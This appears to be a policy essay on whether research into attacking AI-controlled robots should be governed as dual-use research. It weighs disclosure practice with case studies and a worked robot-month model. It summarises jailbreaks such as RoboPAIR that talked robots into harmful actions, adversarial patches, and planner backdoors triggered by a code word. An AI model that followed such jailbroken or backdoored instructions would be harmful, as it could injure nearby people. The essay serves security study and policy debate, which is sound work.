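# Should research on attacking autonomous robots be governed as dual-use research?

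## What does it mean to subvert a robot, and why is the research called dual-use?

Robot security research is the branch of computer security that looks for ways to make robots do what their owners do not want. It covers vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers, drones, four-legged patrol robots and humanoids. Many of these robots now run on embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Researchers publish much of what they find, and manufacturers can use these papers to repair their robots, but attackers can also use them to turn a robot against people nearby.

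Governments already supervise some dual-use work, including certain experiments on dangerous germs and the export of software for breaking into computers. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) find no regulation specific to robotics and little guidance on what roboticists should release. Whether research on attacking robots needs its own supervision depends a good deal on what an attack is and what a researcher makes available by publishing one.

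### How a present-day robot is put together

A robot senses its surroundings and its own movement through cameras, microphones, laser range-finders, satellite positioning and sensors in its joints. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, groups attacks on perception by type of sensor, because an attacker can deceive each type separately.

Software uses the sensor data to decide what the robot does. Engineers used to write separate programs for perception, planning and movement. Many newer robots instead rely on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 pairs such a network with a second model that reasons (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). The reasoning model handles conversation with the user,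 interprets the scene, plans the steps of a task that may last several minutes, and passes each step to the vision-language-action model, which moves the limbs. The current release, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, keeps this pairing. A smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2 runs on the robot itself without a network connection, and developers can adapt it to a new two-armed body in a few hours. The same model can therefore run in many different robots, and any weakness in it may be present in all of them.

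Below the model, control software converts the model's output into motor currents. The robot also contains a good deal of ordinary computing. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security firm Alias Robotics took apart a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid with 43 degrees of freedom that, for security purposes, resembles a small office network. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes its two onboard computers, 22 background programs, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, phone app and standing connections to the maker's servers, which deliver updates and receive data about the robot's state.

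### Four ways in

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write the behaviour of a vision-language-action model as a probability:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid v_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, l)$$

This is the chance that the robot makes movement *a* at time *t*, given the camera images *v* so far, the state *s* of its joints, and the instruction *l*. The symbol θ stands for all the numbers inside the network. Developers set these numbers by training the network, mostly through imitation. People demonstrate tasks, and developers adjust θ until the network gives high probability to the movements the demonstrators made.

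An attacker can change the formula's output by tampering with what the robot senses (*v* or *s*), the instructions it receives (*l*), or the training that produced θ. An attacker can also leave the formula alone and take over the computer that passes *a* to the motors.

That last route is ordinary hacking and needs no knowledge of AI. The security firm IOActive, working with Alias Robotics, tested a robot lawnmower whose maker had built the same credentials into every machine. Starting from one lawnmower, the testers reached the maker's server and could have commanded any of the 267 robots connected to it, according to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026). Radio links and cloud accounts make such attacks possible from a distance. In December 2026 a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference opened a database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Attackers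 could exploit 79% of the 1,134 assessed weaknesses over a network or from nearby, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

Misleading sensor input works on the model. An adversarial input is an image, object or sound that someone has designed to make a learned model err. The usual example is a printed patch: with the patch in the camera's view, the robot fumbles a task it otherwise performs well. *AttackVLA* (2025) compares a range of such attacks in simulation and draws a distinction that matters for judging harm. Making a robot fail is one thing. Steering it through a long series of movements of the attacker's choosing is much harder, and researchers had hardly explored it by late 2025. Patches have also had trouble outside the laboratory. According to *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), an early flat patch failed in real deployments because it did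 not hold up as the robot's view changed. (That paper proposes a rival kind of attack, so its judgement of the competition deserves some caution.)

An attacker can also subvert a robot by talking to it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and a robot that takes its orders through a language model is vulnerable to the same attack. At the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, presenters talked a Unitree robot dog into attacking a person, as Antipov reported in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (2026). This kind of attack doesn't require a fault in the robot's perception. *From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey, notes more generally that a planner can choose unsafe actions even when perception is correct, and that undetected planning errors may compound because each action changes what the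 robot sees next.

Deceiving a robot's senses and manipulating its orders can overlap. At a Taiwanese security conference in 2026, a robot dog was about to make a heart gesture when researchers held a leaflet printed with words about fighting in front of it. It threw a punch instead, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. The camera worked correctly, but the model used the leaflet's text to decide what to do.

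The remaining method is to plant a backdoor during training. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off; until then, the robot behaves normally. Computer scientists at Binghamton University planted one in an AI model that plans for robots, and a single secret code word was enough to set off harmful behaviour, as DeGeurin reported in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026). The same team also published a defence, a system for catching unsafe plans before the robot carries them out, which Patel describes in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (2026). To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs some access to the model or its training data. This is plausible because, as Li and colleagues point out, developers typically train these models on demonstrations from many sources that nobody may have vetted. *Inject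 Once Survive Later* reports that further training on clean data quickly overwrites earlier backdoors, and it presents a new one meant to survive this.

### What a researcher can release

Someone who finds a way to break into a robot has to decide how much to disclose. The least they can disclose is that a weakness exists. Owners can then take precautions, and anyone who wants to copy the attack learns that there is a weakness to look for but still has to find it.

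An imitator who reads which part fails and why does not have to find the weakness themselves. They still have to build an exploit, which is working code or a working procedure that uses the weakness, and test it, probably on a robot of the same model.

An attack algorithm is a general procedure for finding ways to subvert many systems, so an imitator who has one does not need to understand any particular robot's flaw. Implementing and running the algorithm still takes some skill, but an imitator with working code needs little more than a target.

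Righetti and Boulanin likewise argue that, in robotics generally, a theoretical paper is less "misuse ready" than a mature software package. They add that the publication channel, the intended audience and the quality of the documentation also matter, since even experts struggle to reuse badly documented code. They treat openness as a continuum, and researchers sometimes release only part of their work. Mayoral-Vilches, for example, withheld the method for gaining initial access to the G1 but published a detailed map of its software and some of the tools developed during the research.

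Each of these steps leaves an attacker with less work to do, but later steps don't necessarily give an attack wider reach. Working code against one vacuum cleaner that the maker has already repaired is of very little use to a criminal, while an algorithm that exists only on paper might be very useful.

AI tools also make it faster to get from one step to the next. In IOActive's tests, an AI agent received only a robot's name and access to it, with no documentation or earlier research. Under human guidance, it found 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robots. IOActive concludes that the need for expertise no longer protects robots from attack. IOActive sells security testing and helped write the study, so it has an interest in an alarming conclusion, but the result is hard to dismiss. If an agent can turn a description of a vulnerability into an exploit in hours, publishing the description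 but withholding the code delays attackers less than it used to.

### Two meanings of dual-use

According to Righetti and Boulanin, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined "dual-use" in the 1990s to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. The term has since taken on two meanings. In arms control and export control, it means technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates, it means technology with a good or harmless primary purpose and a harmful secondary one that its developers did not intend, whether or not the military is involved.

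The two older regimes that serve as models for robot research use "dual-use" in different senses. In export control, the term describes goods with both civil and military uses. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, some 40 states agree on which arms and dual-use goods each will control under its own law, and the list now includes certain tools for breaking into devices. The life sciences apply the term to research that could be used for benefit or harm. Their category of "dual-use research of concern" covers work whose results an individual or a military could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

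Robots fit both senses of dual use easily. The open-source flight software Betaflight, for example, is dual use in the export controller's sense, because Ukrainian drone makers build attack drones on it. Attacks on robots fit less neatly. A paper on hijacking a vacuum cleaner has little military interest, though an army facing an enemy's drones would want to read one on hijacking drones. In the second sense, the fit is closer but still odd. Flight software is useful in itself and causes harm when diverted, whereas an attack paper consists of the harmful procedure and does good only if someone reads it and repairs something. Righetti and Boulanin attribute the harm from insecure open-source robot software to developers' neglect of security, and do not class hackable robots as dual use. The label therefore settles nothing about robot attacks, but it does show the need to measure how often and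 how fast publication leads to repair.

### Telling the maker first, or telling everyone

Security researchers have their own customs for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the manufacturer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything at once, without warning the manufacturer first. Defenders of full disclosure argue that owners deserve to know about flaws in the robots in their homes and that some companies act only under public pressure. Critics answer that it leaves every owner exposed to attack until a fix arrives.

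Much of practice falls between the two. In March 2026 a researcher reported a flaw in Shark robot vacuums to their maker. The flaw was still unfixed when James covered it in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (2026) on 17 July. According to the researcher's record, cited by Modern Robotics & A.I., the company fixed it on its own servers on 20 July, so owners had nothing to install. The timing suggests that publicity sped up the fix, but doesn't prove it.

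Coordinated disclosure also requires a maker that will accept reports. When IOActive and Alias Robotics reported flaws in a powered exoskeleton, its maker replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". The maker must also be able to fix the flaw, which may not be possible when an attack works on a whole class of AI models.

### Four test cases

Four cases, lettered A to D, cover most of the ground on which any rule for publication has to work.

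In Case A, a researcher finds one flaw in one robot model and reports it to a responsive maker. Olivier Laflamme's work on the G1 EDU, a version of the Unitree humanoid, is close to this case. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree closed a hole in its cloud service in July 2026 and that Laflamme published his work on 27 August. Laflamme says Unitree released new software for the robot itself on 1 September, and he has praised the company's speed. Not every maker is as responsive. In the December database, only half of the 255 robot-specific entries had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of those for AI software.

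Case B is a flaw that could let an attack spread by radio from each hijacked robot to others in range. The same G1 research raised this possibility. Laflamme tested it on two robots in one room, and the July repair blocks the attack sequence he demonstrated. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes an earlier Bluetooth flaw across several Unitree models with the same potential. The maker can repair a flaw like this too, but a slow repair does much more harm, because each robot that hasn't been updated endangers those nearby.

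Case C is a general algorithm that finds jailbreaks for many robots, so there is no single manufacturer to notify. Such an algorithm can also originate outside robotics. *AttackVLA* describes how researchers adapted a widely used method for attacking language models to vision-language-action models. Developers can block particular jailbreaks as they are found, but anyone who has the algorithm can search for more.

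Case D is a physical object that confuses many vision-language-action models. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) presents a patch attack that transfers from one model to another. Such transfer is plausible because, as Li and colleagues explain, most of these models take their image-processing component from a few large pretrained networks and change it little. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that a patch can still disrupt a robot when the attacker has seen only the first part of its movements, a more realistic condition than earlier work assumed. Changing camera views may keep such objects unreliable for some time. If they become reliable, developers may have to retrain the model, because there will be no faulty line of code to correct. There would also be almost no steps between a description and a working exploit, since a clear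 picture of the object in a paper might be all an imitator needs.

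## What attacks on robots have been published, and what followed?

RoboPAIR, the first algorithm built to jailbreak robots, appeared in 2024 and is an example of Case C. The paper that introduced it also gives reasons for publishing, which few robot security papers do.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues tested a jailbreaking attack on three systems that gave an attacker different amounts of access. Dolphins, a self-driving model from NVIDIA, is open source, so an attacker can inspect all of it. The Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle from Clearpath Robotics, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The researchers knew how the planner worked but could not alter the control software beneath it. They could only give voice commands to the Unitree Go2, a robot dog on sale since 2023.

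The team drew up seven harmful actions for each system, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each one five times. The table shows how many of the 35 attempts on each system succeeded.

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Simple rewording | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed, hand-written template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| Older algorithm for jailbreaking chatbots | 9 | 5 | 17 |
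| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

A perfect score overstates the danger, because the figures measure how often the researchers got past a refusal, not how often someone would get hurt. Dolphins only wrote driving plans, and no car moved. The Go2 had to carry out each action physically, but many of the actions were harmless in themselves. To "deliver a bomb", it walked a short way and sat down with no bomb on its back. The result closest to real danger came from a side experiment in which the team got the Go2 to switch off its own obstacle avoidance.

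The row for simple rewording matters more for the question of publication. A person with no algorithm at all could get nearly the same results, and Robey and colleagues themselves ask whether automated methods like theirs are even necessary. So the algorithm probably gave attackers little that they couldn't have found in an afternoon of talking to the robot. (The paper did save them the afternoon, since it prints examples of jailbreaks that worked.)

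Before publishing, the team sent its findings and a draft paper to NVIDIA, Clearpath, Unitree and leading AI companies. It thanks the three robotics companies for thoughtful dialogue but does not report a fix by any of them.

### Why the RoboPAIR team published

Robey and colleagues concede that their findings could enable physical harm, and that this worry is perhaps stronger for robots than for chatbots. They published anyway, for three reasons. First, they judged that the technology did not yet pose a "truly catastrophic risk", because the robots lacked the awareness and reasoning to do harm without targeted prompting in a particular setting, and attacking the Jackal or the Go2 required physical access. Second, they wanted people to understand the weaknesses while there was time to build defences. Third, they expected their attack to lead to better defences, as they say strong attacks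 had done for image recognition and chatbots.

The judgement about catastrophic risk concerned the robots of 2024 and is now dated. Google DeepMind's current robot models plan tasks that last several minutes. The need for physical access also protects the Go2 less than it did, because in September 2025 other researchers published a way to take it over from Bluetooth range.

An early warning helps only if someone acts on it, and the evidence that this happens is discouraging. Unitree had the RoboPAIR findings in 2024, but in 2026 the Black Hat presenters could still use verbal prompts to make one of its robot dogs act violently. However, nobody has shown that their attack relied on the weakness reported to Unitree in 2024, and the company may have changed a good deal in between.

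The RoboPAIR paper discusses how a command to a robot is often harmful only in context. Walking forward is fine unless someone is standing in the way. A filter that looks for dangerous words will therefore miss dangerous commands, and the paper calls for hard physical limits on what a robot can do that take account of its surroundings. A robot maker that rents its language model from another company may also be unable to retrain it.

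### Attacks on the models themselves

Later research has turned to vision-language-action models. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a small ball with a printed pattern that disrupts a robot's work when the ball is in view, an example of Case D. They tested it in a simulator where two models, Pi0 and RDT, controlled a two-armed robot through 13 tasks, from simple grasping to assembly. The attack needed no access to the inside of either model. The ball cut average task success by 31.2% to 39.9%, depending on the model.

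In the more difficult scenes, with random lighting and clutter, success fell to about 2% for both models. Those scenes are harder for a robot even without the ball, so that figure overstates the ball's own effect. The team also tested a physical copy of the ball on a real two-armed robot and reported a transfer rate from simulation of 81% to 82%. This result matters most because an early flat patch had failed when the camera view changed, and Yang and colleagues designed the ball to work from many angles.

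The ball makes a robot fail at its task by sending the arm off course or making the gripper miss, but the attacker cannot control where the arm goes instead. In a warehouse, this would mean dropped parts and lost time. Near people, an erratic arm could injure someone, though the experiments measured failed tasks, not injuries.

The Binghamton University team studied backdoors. A language model turned a request to slice an apple into a six-step plan for the team's robot. When a trigger word activated the backdoor, the robot cut a model of a human hand instead, DeGeurin reports. Shiqi Zhang, a computer scientist on the team, explained the motive in a university statement: "you can't just blindly trust LLMs with robots."

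The attack paper went online in April 2025 and the defence paper in January 2026, so for about nine months anyone could read how to plant the backdoor but not how the team proposed to catch it. The team then presented the two together in 2026 at IROS, a large robotics conference, and press coverage treated them as a pair. The delay probably did little damage, given the access an attacker needs, but it made the defence a weaker safeguard.

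### Flaws in particular products

Flaws in products are better documented than attacks on models because there is a manufacturer to notify and usually a date on which it released a fix.

Unitree's response to security researchers changed considerably within a year. In spring 2025, two researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, tried to tell the company about a Bluetooth flaw in several of its robots. They tried LinkedIn, GitHub and numerous email addresses, starting in April or May (BeyondMachines, 2025, gives both months). Unitree set up an address for security reports only after two weeks of discussion, and then showed little interest in the reports. The researchers published their findings on 20 September, when the flaw was still present in the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*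 (2025).

Nine days later Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). The publicity seems to have prompted the announcement, though the company may have been working on the fixes before the story broke. Four months of private messages had produced nothing that owners could install.

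Unitree responded much better to Olivier Laflamme's work on the G1 EDU in 2026. He found the hole in the company's cloud service in May. According to his timeline, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), Unitree repaired the service between 1 July and 6 August and paid him a $5,000 bounty on 6 August. (Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he received $6,700 in total.) The improvement may be due to the bad publicity of 2025, or to the company's ordinary growth as it sold more robots.

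This disclosure also left a gap, because Laflamme, by his own account, published five days before Unitree released the new software for the robot itself. The day after he published, The Hacker News could not find any Unitree guidance that named a fixed version. The cloud repair did not remove the flaws inside the robot, and someone who had obtained a particular robot's key before the repair could still have used them. If Laflamme knew that the update was days away, he would have lost very little by waiting for it. He has not verified himself that the update works.

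A maker that responds quickly can still sell insecure robots. Another flaw in the Go2, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, became public on 24 October, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026).

Shark's robot vacuums are the strongest case for publishing a flaw when the maker fails to act. A researcher known as tokay0 reported a flaw in them in March, waited until the customary 90 days had passed, and published it on 13 July, according to CyberInsider (2026). The maker, SharkNinja, took no effective action in about four months of private contact, but did so within a week of publication. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* sets the same 90-day deadline for an earlier database of robot flaws.

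Technical difficulty doesn't seem to explain the delay. Tom's Hardware points out that the company only had to change permissions in its own cloud account. The company later said it had "completely addressed" the flaw, according to Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026).

But the flaw did create a real risk that week, because it let someone with one Shark vacuum send commands to others, and some models have cameras. The researcher took control only of vacuums he had bought himself, but in 24 hours of watching one region of the cloud service, he saw about 674,000 devices respond to a probe (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). As far as anyone knows, nobody hacked those devices, but the figure roughly indicates how many an attacker in that region could have tried to reach.

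In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, accidentally found a similar flaw in DJI's Romo vacuums. He wanted to steer his new vacuum with a game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. DJI repaired the flaw within weeks and Azdoufal later collected $30,000, according to Tom's Hardware, which puts the number of vacuums at about 6,700. Azdoufal was not doing security research when he found the flaw, so a rule requiring researchers to submit projects for review would not have applied to him.

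Disclosure has gone worst for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics used by armed forces and security teams. Spanish researchers reported three flaws through INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), dated 27 July, rates all three as high severity. With one, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras and steer it without a password. Another could let an intruder join a session unnoticed, and the third could lock out the rightful operator.

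INCIBE also wrote in the advisory that "no solution has been reported", and Modern Robotics & A.I. still cited that line on 4 December, more than four months later. Ghost Robotics may have given its military customers a fix and told nobody else. If it hasn't, INCIBE, a public agency, has described unfixed weaknesses in a robot that armies use. But the advisory gave operators a reason to guard the robot's Wi-Fi, since an attacker would have to get onto that local network before exploiting the weaknesses.

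The Japanese vulnerability database JVN iPedia (2026) lists several flaws in a robot from Hellohas Robotics, one of which let a stranger connect to it and operate it. The company says it has notified every user and updated every affected product. This is probably easier for a company that knows its customers than for one that sells robot vacuum cleaners through shops.

### How often makers repair their robots

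Individual disclosures can mislead, because the ones that reach the news tend to involve a very good or very bad response. The closest thing to a broader count is the December 2026 database of robot weaknesses, which the Robotic Hacking Community built with help from the security firm VicOne. The first analysis, which Modern Robotics & A.I. reported, uses data up to 16 November.

A much smaller share of robot records (127 of 255) than of AI software records have confirmed fixes, but part of the gap may arise because repairs to AI software are easier to see. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can check whether its developers have corrected a fault. A robot maker can repair its cloud service without announcing it, leaving outsiders no way to tell whether the flaw was fixed. The other 128 robot records therefore include both unrepaired flaws and flaws that were repaired quietly, and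 the published figures don't separate the two.

An attacker could use 167 of the 255 flaws over a network, without a login or any action by the robot's user. Across all the assessed records, including those for AI software, only eight required someone to touch the hardware. Published flaws therefore rarely require physical access, the obstacle that reassured the RoboPAIR team in 2024.

The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws, or 31.8%, could seriously affect physical safety. It stresses that this figure comes from its own analysis, not from a count of actual attacks. The other two-thirds would presumably harm privacy or data, or stop a robot working. Even if the group counted too few dangerous flaws, most published robot flaws look more like ordinary computer flaws than ways to injure people.

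### Has anyone misused a published attack?

In the best-known hijacking of home robots, strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities in May 2024. They shouted racist abuse through the speakers, and in Los Angeles one used a vacuum to chase a family's dog, Australia's ABC News reported that October.

Based on the dates, the intruders could have learned from published research. In December 2023, five months before the incidents, security researchers showed at a hacker conference that an intruder could get around the PIN protecting an Ecovacs vacuum's camera and remote control. A talk in August 2024 covered taking over the company's robots by Bluetooth, but the intruders could not have learned from it because it took place after the incidents.

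Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other services. That would explain how the intruders got into the owners' accounts, but it would not by itself get them past the PIN. They may have learned the method from the conference talk, worked it out independently, or guessed the PINs, and no public evidence shows which. If the talk did help them, Ecovacs had also had five months to fix the flaw.

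There is even less evidence about whether anyone exploited the flaws disclosed in 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw, and INCIBE marks none of the three Vision 60 flaws as exploited. OffSeq lists the October flaw in the Go2 as not known to be exploited, but its data were less than half an hour old at the time, so that entry is very weak evidence.

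These sources would also miss some kinds of misuse. The Ecovacs owners noticed because the intruders shouted at them. Someone who quietly watched through a vacuum's camera or joined a Vision 60 session unseen might never be noticed. Someone would probably have reported an injury, so the record is better evidence that hijacked robots have rarely hurt people than that nobody has used them to spy.

No publicly known crime has involved RoboPAIR, a patterned ball or a backdoor in a robot's planner. One reason may be that few robots near the public run on the models these attacks target. Another is that criminals have easier methods. A leaked password was apparently enough to get into an Ecovacs account, and someone who wants a dangerous robot can buy one and modify it. Robey and colleagues note that people have already fitted the Go2 with guns and flamethrowers, which didn't require a jailbreak.

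## When does publishing an attack do more good than harm?

Criminals have made little visible use of published attacks on robots. That alone doesn't show that publishing them was wise, because manufacturers have often been slow to use them too. Judging that requires comparing how much a paper helps attackers with how much it helps the people trying to stop them, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for doing so.

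In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Other researchers objected, and many took their arguments from computer security. They argued that malicious people would build their own model anyway, and that defenders needed to study the threat to prepare for it. After this dispute, Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments hold outside computer security.

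### What each side gains

Publication helps an attacker only if it supplies something the attacker would otherwise lack. Some attackers would have found the weakness themselves or heard about it from other attackers, and some lack the skill or equipment to use a paper. The people who gain most can apply a result but could not have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on what the researcher releases, since working code extends it to people with very little skill and an unusual insight extends it to experts who would have missed it.

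For RoboPAIR the zone was nearly empty, because simply rewording a harmful request worked almost as well.

Publishing an attack helps defenders only if it brings more people to work on a solution, a solution exists, and that solution reaches the machines at risk. Defenders may already know about the weakness, or be unable to use a paper about it. A website's owner can remove a flaw by correcting the site, but a flaw in a type of door lock remains until somebody changes every lock.

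Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. Every team could say this, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Their framework also leaves out the general benefits of open science, which could still make a paper worth publishing even if it makes attacks somewhat easier.

### Why software may be a poor guide

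Software flaws are unusually well suited to publication. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws are also fairly easy to find, so keeping them secret gives less protection than keeping a difficult scientific discovery secret.

In some other fields, publishing an attack does less to help defenders. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, with some justification, because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. For some viruses, nobody knows how to make a vaccine, so a paper on how to manufacture such a virus gives defenders little help.

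Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws because much of it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, and no software update will stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does.

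But that argument is mostly about AI as the attacker's tool. In research on attacking robots, the AI is the target, and the manufacturer can sometimes repair the robot. If a lawnmower maker builds the same credentials into every machine, that is an ordinary software flaw, and the usual practices of software security suit it well. A printed pattern that misleads a robot's model is more like the master key, because the weakness it exploits is harder to repair. So whether the doubts about AI research apply to an attack on a robot depends on how hard the weakness is to repair.

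### A worked example

The following example uses round figures, not measurements, to illustrate how much each of these factors matters.

Suppose 10,000 robots of one model are in use and a researcher finds a flaw in all of them. A robot-month is one month that one robot spends with the flaw unfixed and known to attackers. The aim is to keep the total number of robot-months low over the next 24 months.

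If the researcher publishes immediately, all attackers learn of the attack at once. The publicity prompts the maker to act, and half the robots get a fix after two months, while the rest never get one. All 10,000 robots are therefore vulnerable for the first two months and 5,000 for the remaining 22, which gives 10,000 × 2 + 5,000 × 22 = 130,000 robot-months.

Now suppose the researcher tells only the maker and never publishes. Without public pressure, the maker takes six months and the fix reaches only 30% of the robots. But attackers now have to find the flaw themselves. If they do so at a constant rate *r* per month, the chance that they know about it by month *t* is 1 − e^(−rt). The expected total is

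$$10{,}000\int_0^{6}\left(1-e^{-rt}\right)dt \;+\; 7{,}000\int_6^{24}\left(1-e^{-rt}\right)dt$$

Each integral adds up the chance, over time, that attackers know the attack, and is multiplied by the number of unfixed robots. From 0 to *T*, the integral equals *T* − (1 − e^(−rT))/*r*. At *r* = 0.02, the two terms are 3,460 and 32,150, which total about 36,000 robot-months. At *r* = 0.5, they are 41,000 and 125,300, which total about 166,000.

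Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker about the flaw, waits three months and publishes when the fix comes out. Half of the 10,000 robots get the fix. The other 5,000 remain exposed for the next 21 months, a total of 105,000 robot-months. Attackers who find the flaw during the three-month wait add 880 robot-months if *r*, the monthly rate of independent discovery, is 0.02, and 14,460 if it is 0.5.

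The table gives the totals for these two rates and for two others.

| Average time until attackers find the flaw | *r* per month | Publish at once | Tell the maker, publish at month 3 | Tell the maker, never publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 months | 0.02 | 130,000 | 106,000 | 36,000 |
| 10 months | 0.1 | 130,000 | 109,000 | 109,000 |
| 2 months | 0.5 | 130,000 | 119,000 | 166,000 |
| 2 weeks | 2 | 130,000 | 130,000 | 181,000 |

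Silence is by far the best choice when attackers are slow and the worst when they are fast. It keeps attackers from learning about the flaw for longer, but it also leads to fewer and later repairs. The delay helps a great deal if attackers would need about four years to find the flaw, but if they need two months, it helps very little, and 7,000 robots are still unfixed at the end. The two policies of telling the maker do equally well at about *r* = 0.1. At about *r* = 2, even the three-month wait stops being worthwhile.

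All the benefit of publishing in this example comes from the extra repairs. Suppose the maker would have fixed half the robots by month 3 without publicity. Silence would then result in about 25,000 robot-months at *r* = 0.02, compared with 106,000 for coordinated disclosure. At *r* = 0.5 the totals are 117,000 and 119,000, so publishing makes little difference. Someone who wants to publish an attack therefore needs a reason to think publication will change what the maker or the owners do, unless attackers would soon have the attack anyway.

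The count gives the same weight to a vacuum cleaner that leaks its floor plan and a humanoid that might hit someone. It also groups all attackers together, as if either all or none of them knew of an attack, although an attack known only to one intelligence service poses a different danger from one that any burglar can download. These omissions mostly make publication look safer than it is. But the count, which covers 10,000 existing robots over two years, also omits some benefits of publication. Buyers who read about a flaw can choose another robot, owners can disconnect theirs, and engineers can design the next model better. For attacks on learned models, these may be the main benefits.

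### How soon would someone else find the flaw?

Before AI could search for flaws, the best estimates of *r* were low. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained rare data on more than 200 exploits for flaws that had no public fix. Over a year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile, which implies an *r* of roughly 0.005. The 6.9-year average life they report implies an *r* nearer 0.012. At 0.005, the harm from silence in the worked example would be only about 10,000 robot-months.

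In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and found that two independent parties had reported 12.7% of them. The share ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. If those shares built up over a year, *r* was between about 0.01 and 0.02. The first version of the study, which Harvard's Belfer Center released in July 2017, gave 15% to 20% within a year. The team lowered its figures for the two browsers in the study after finding that many apparent rediscoveries in Chrome's records came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice.

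Neither study directly measured how often an adversary secretly finds the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the stockpile study measured how often flaws become public instead. Duplicate reports have a similar limitation, since criminals don't usually report what they find. Discoveries also come in clusters. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for three years. A constant *r* is therefore a simplification, and a researcher who has just found a flaw has more reason than usual to worry that somebody else is about to find it.

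In 2026 AI made the old estimates doubtful, at least for popular open-source software. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel maintainer, who says security reports rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He says most are now correct, and that every day different people report the same bug, which "never happened before". According to new kernel documentation quoted by Slashdot, several researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day.

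In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), kernel maintainer greg k-h wrote that duplicate reports arrive within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once, but doesn't say how long the duplicates take. If they arrive within three months, *r* is about 0.14, and if within one month, about 0.4. Both figures are above the break-even point in the worked example.

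Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wrote that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", and the project now tells people to report them in the open, according to Tom's Hardware. When duplicate reports arrive within days, *r* would be well above 2, and at that level the worked example also favours publishing at once. The policy makes sense for a project whose developers can fix a bug almost immediately, but a robot maker that needs months would benefit much less from it.

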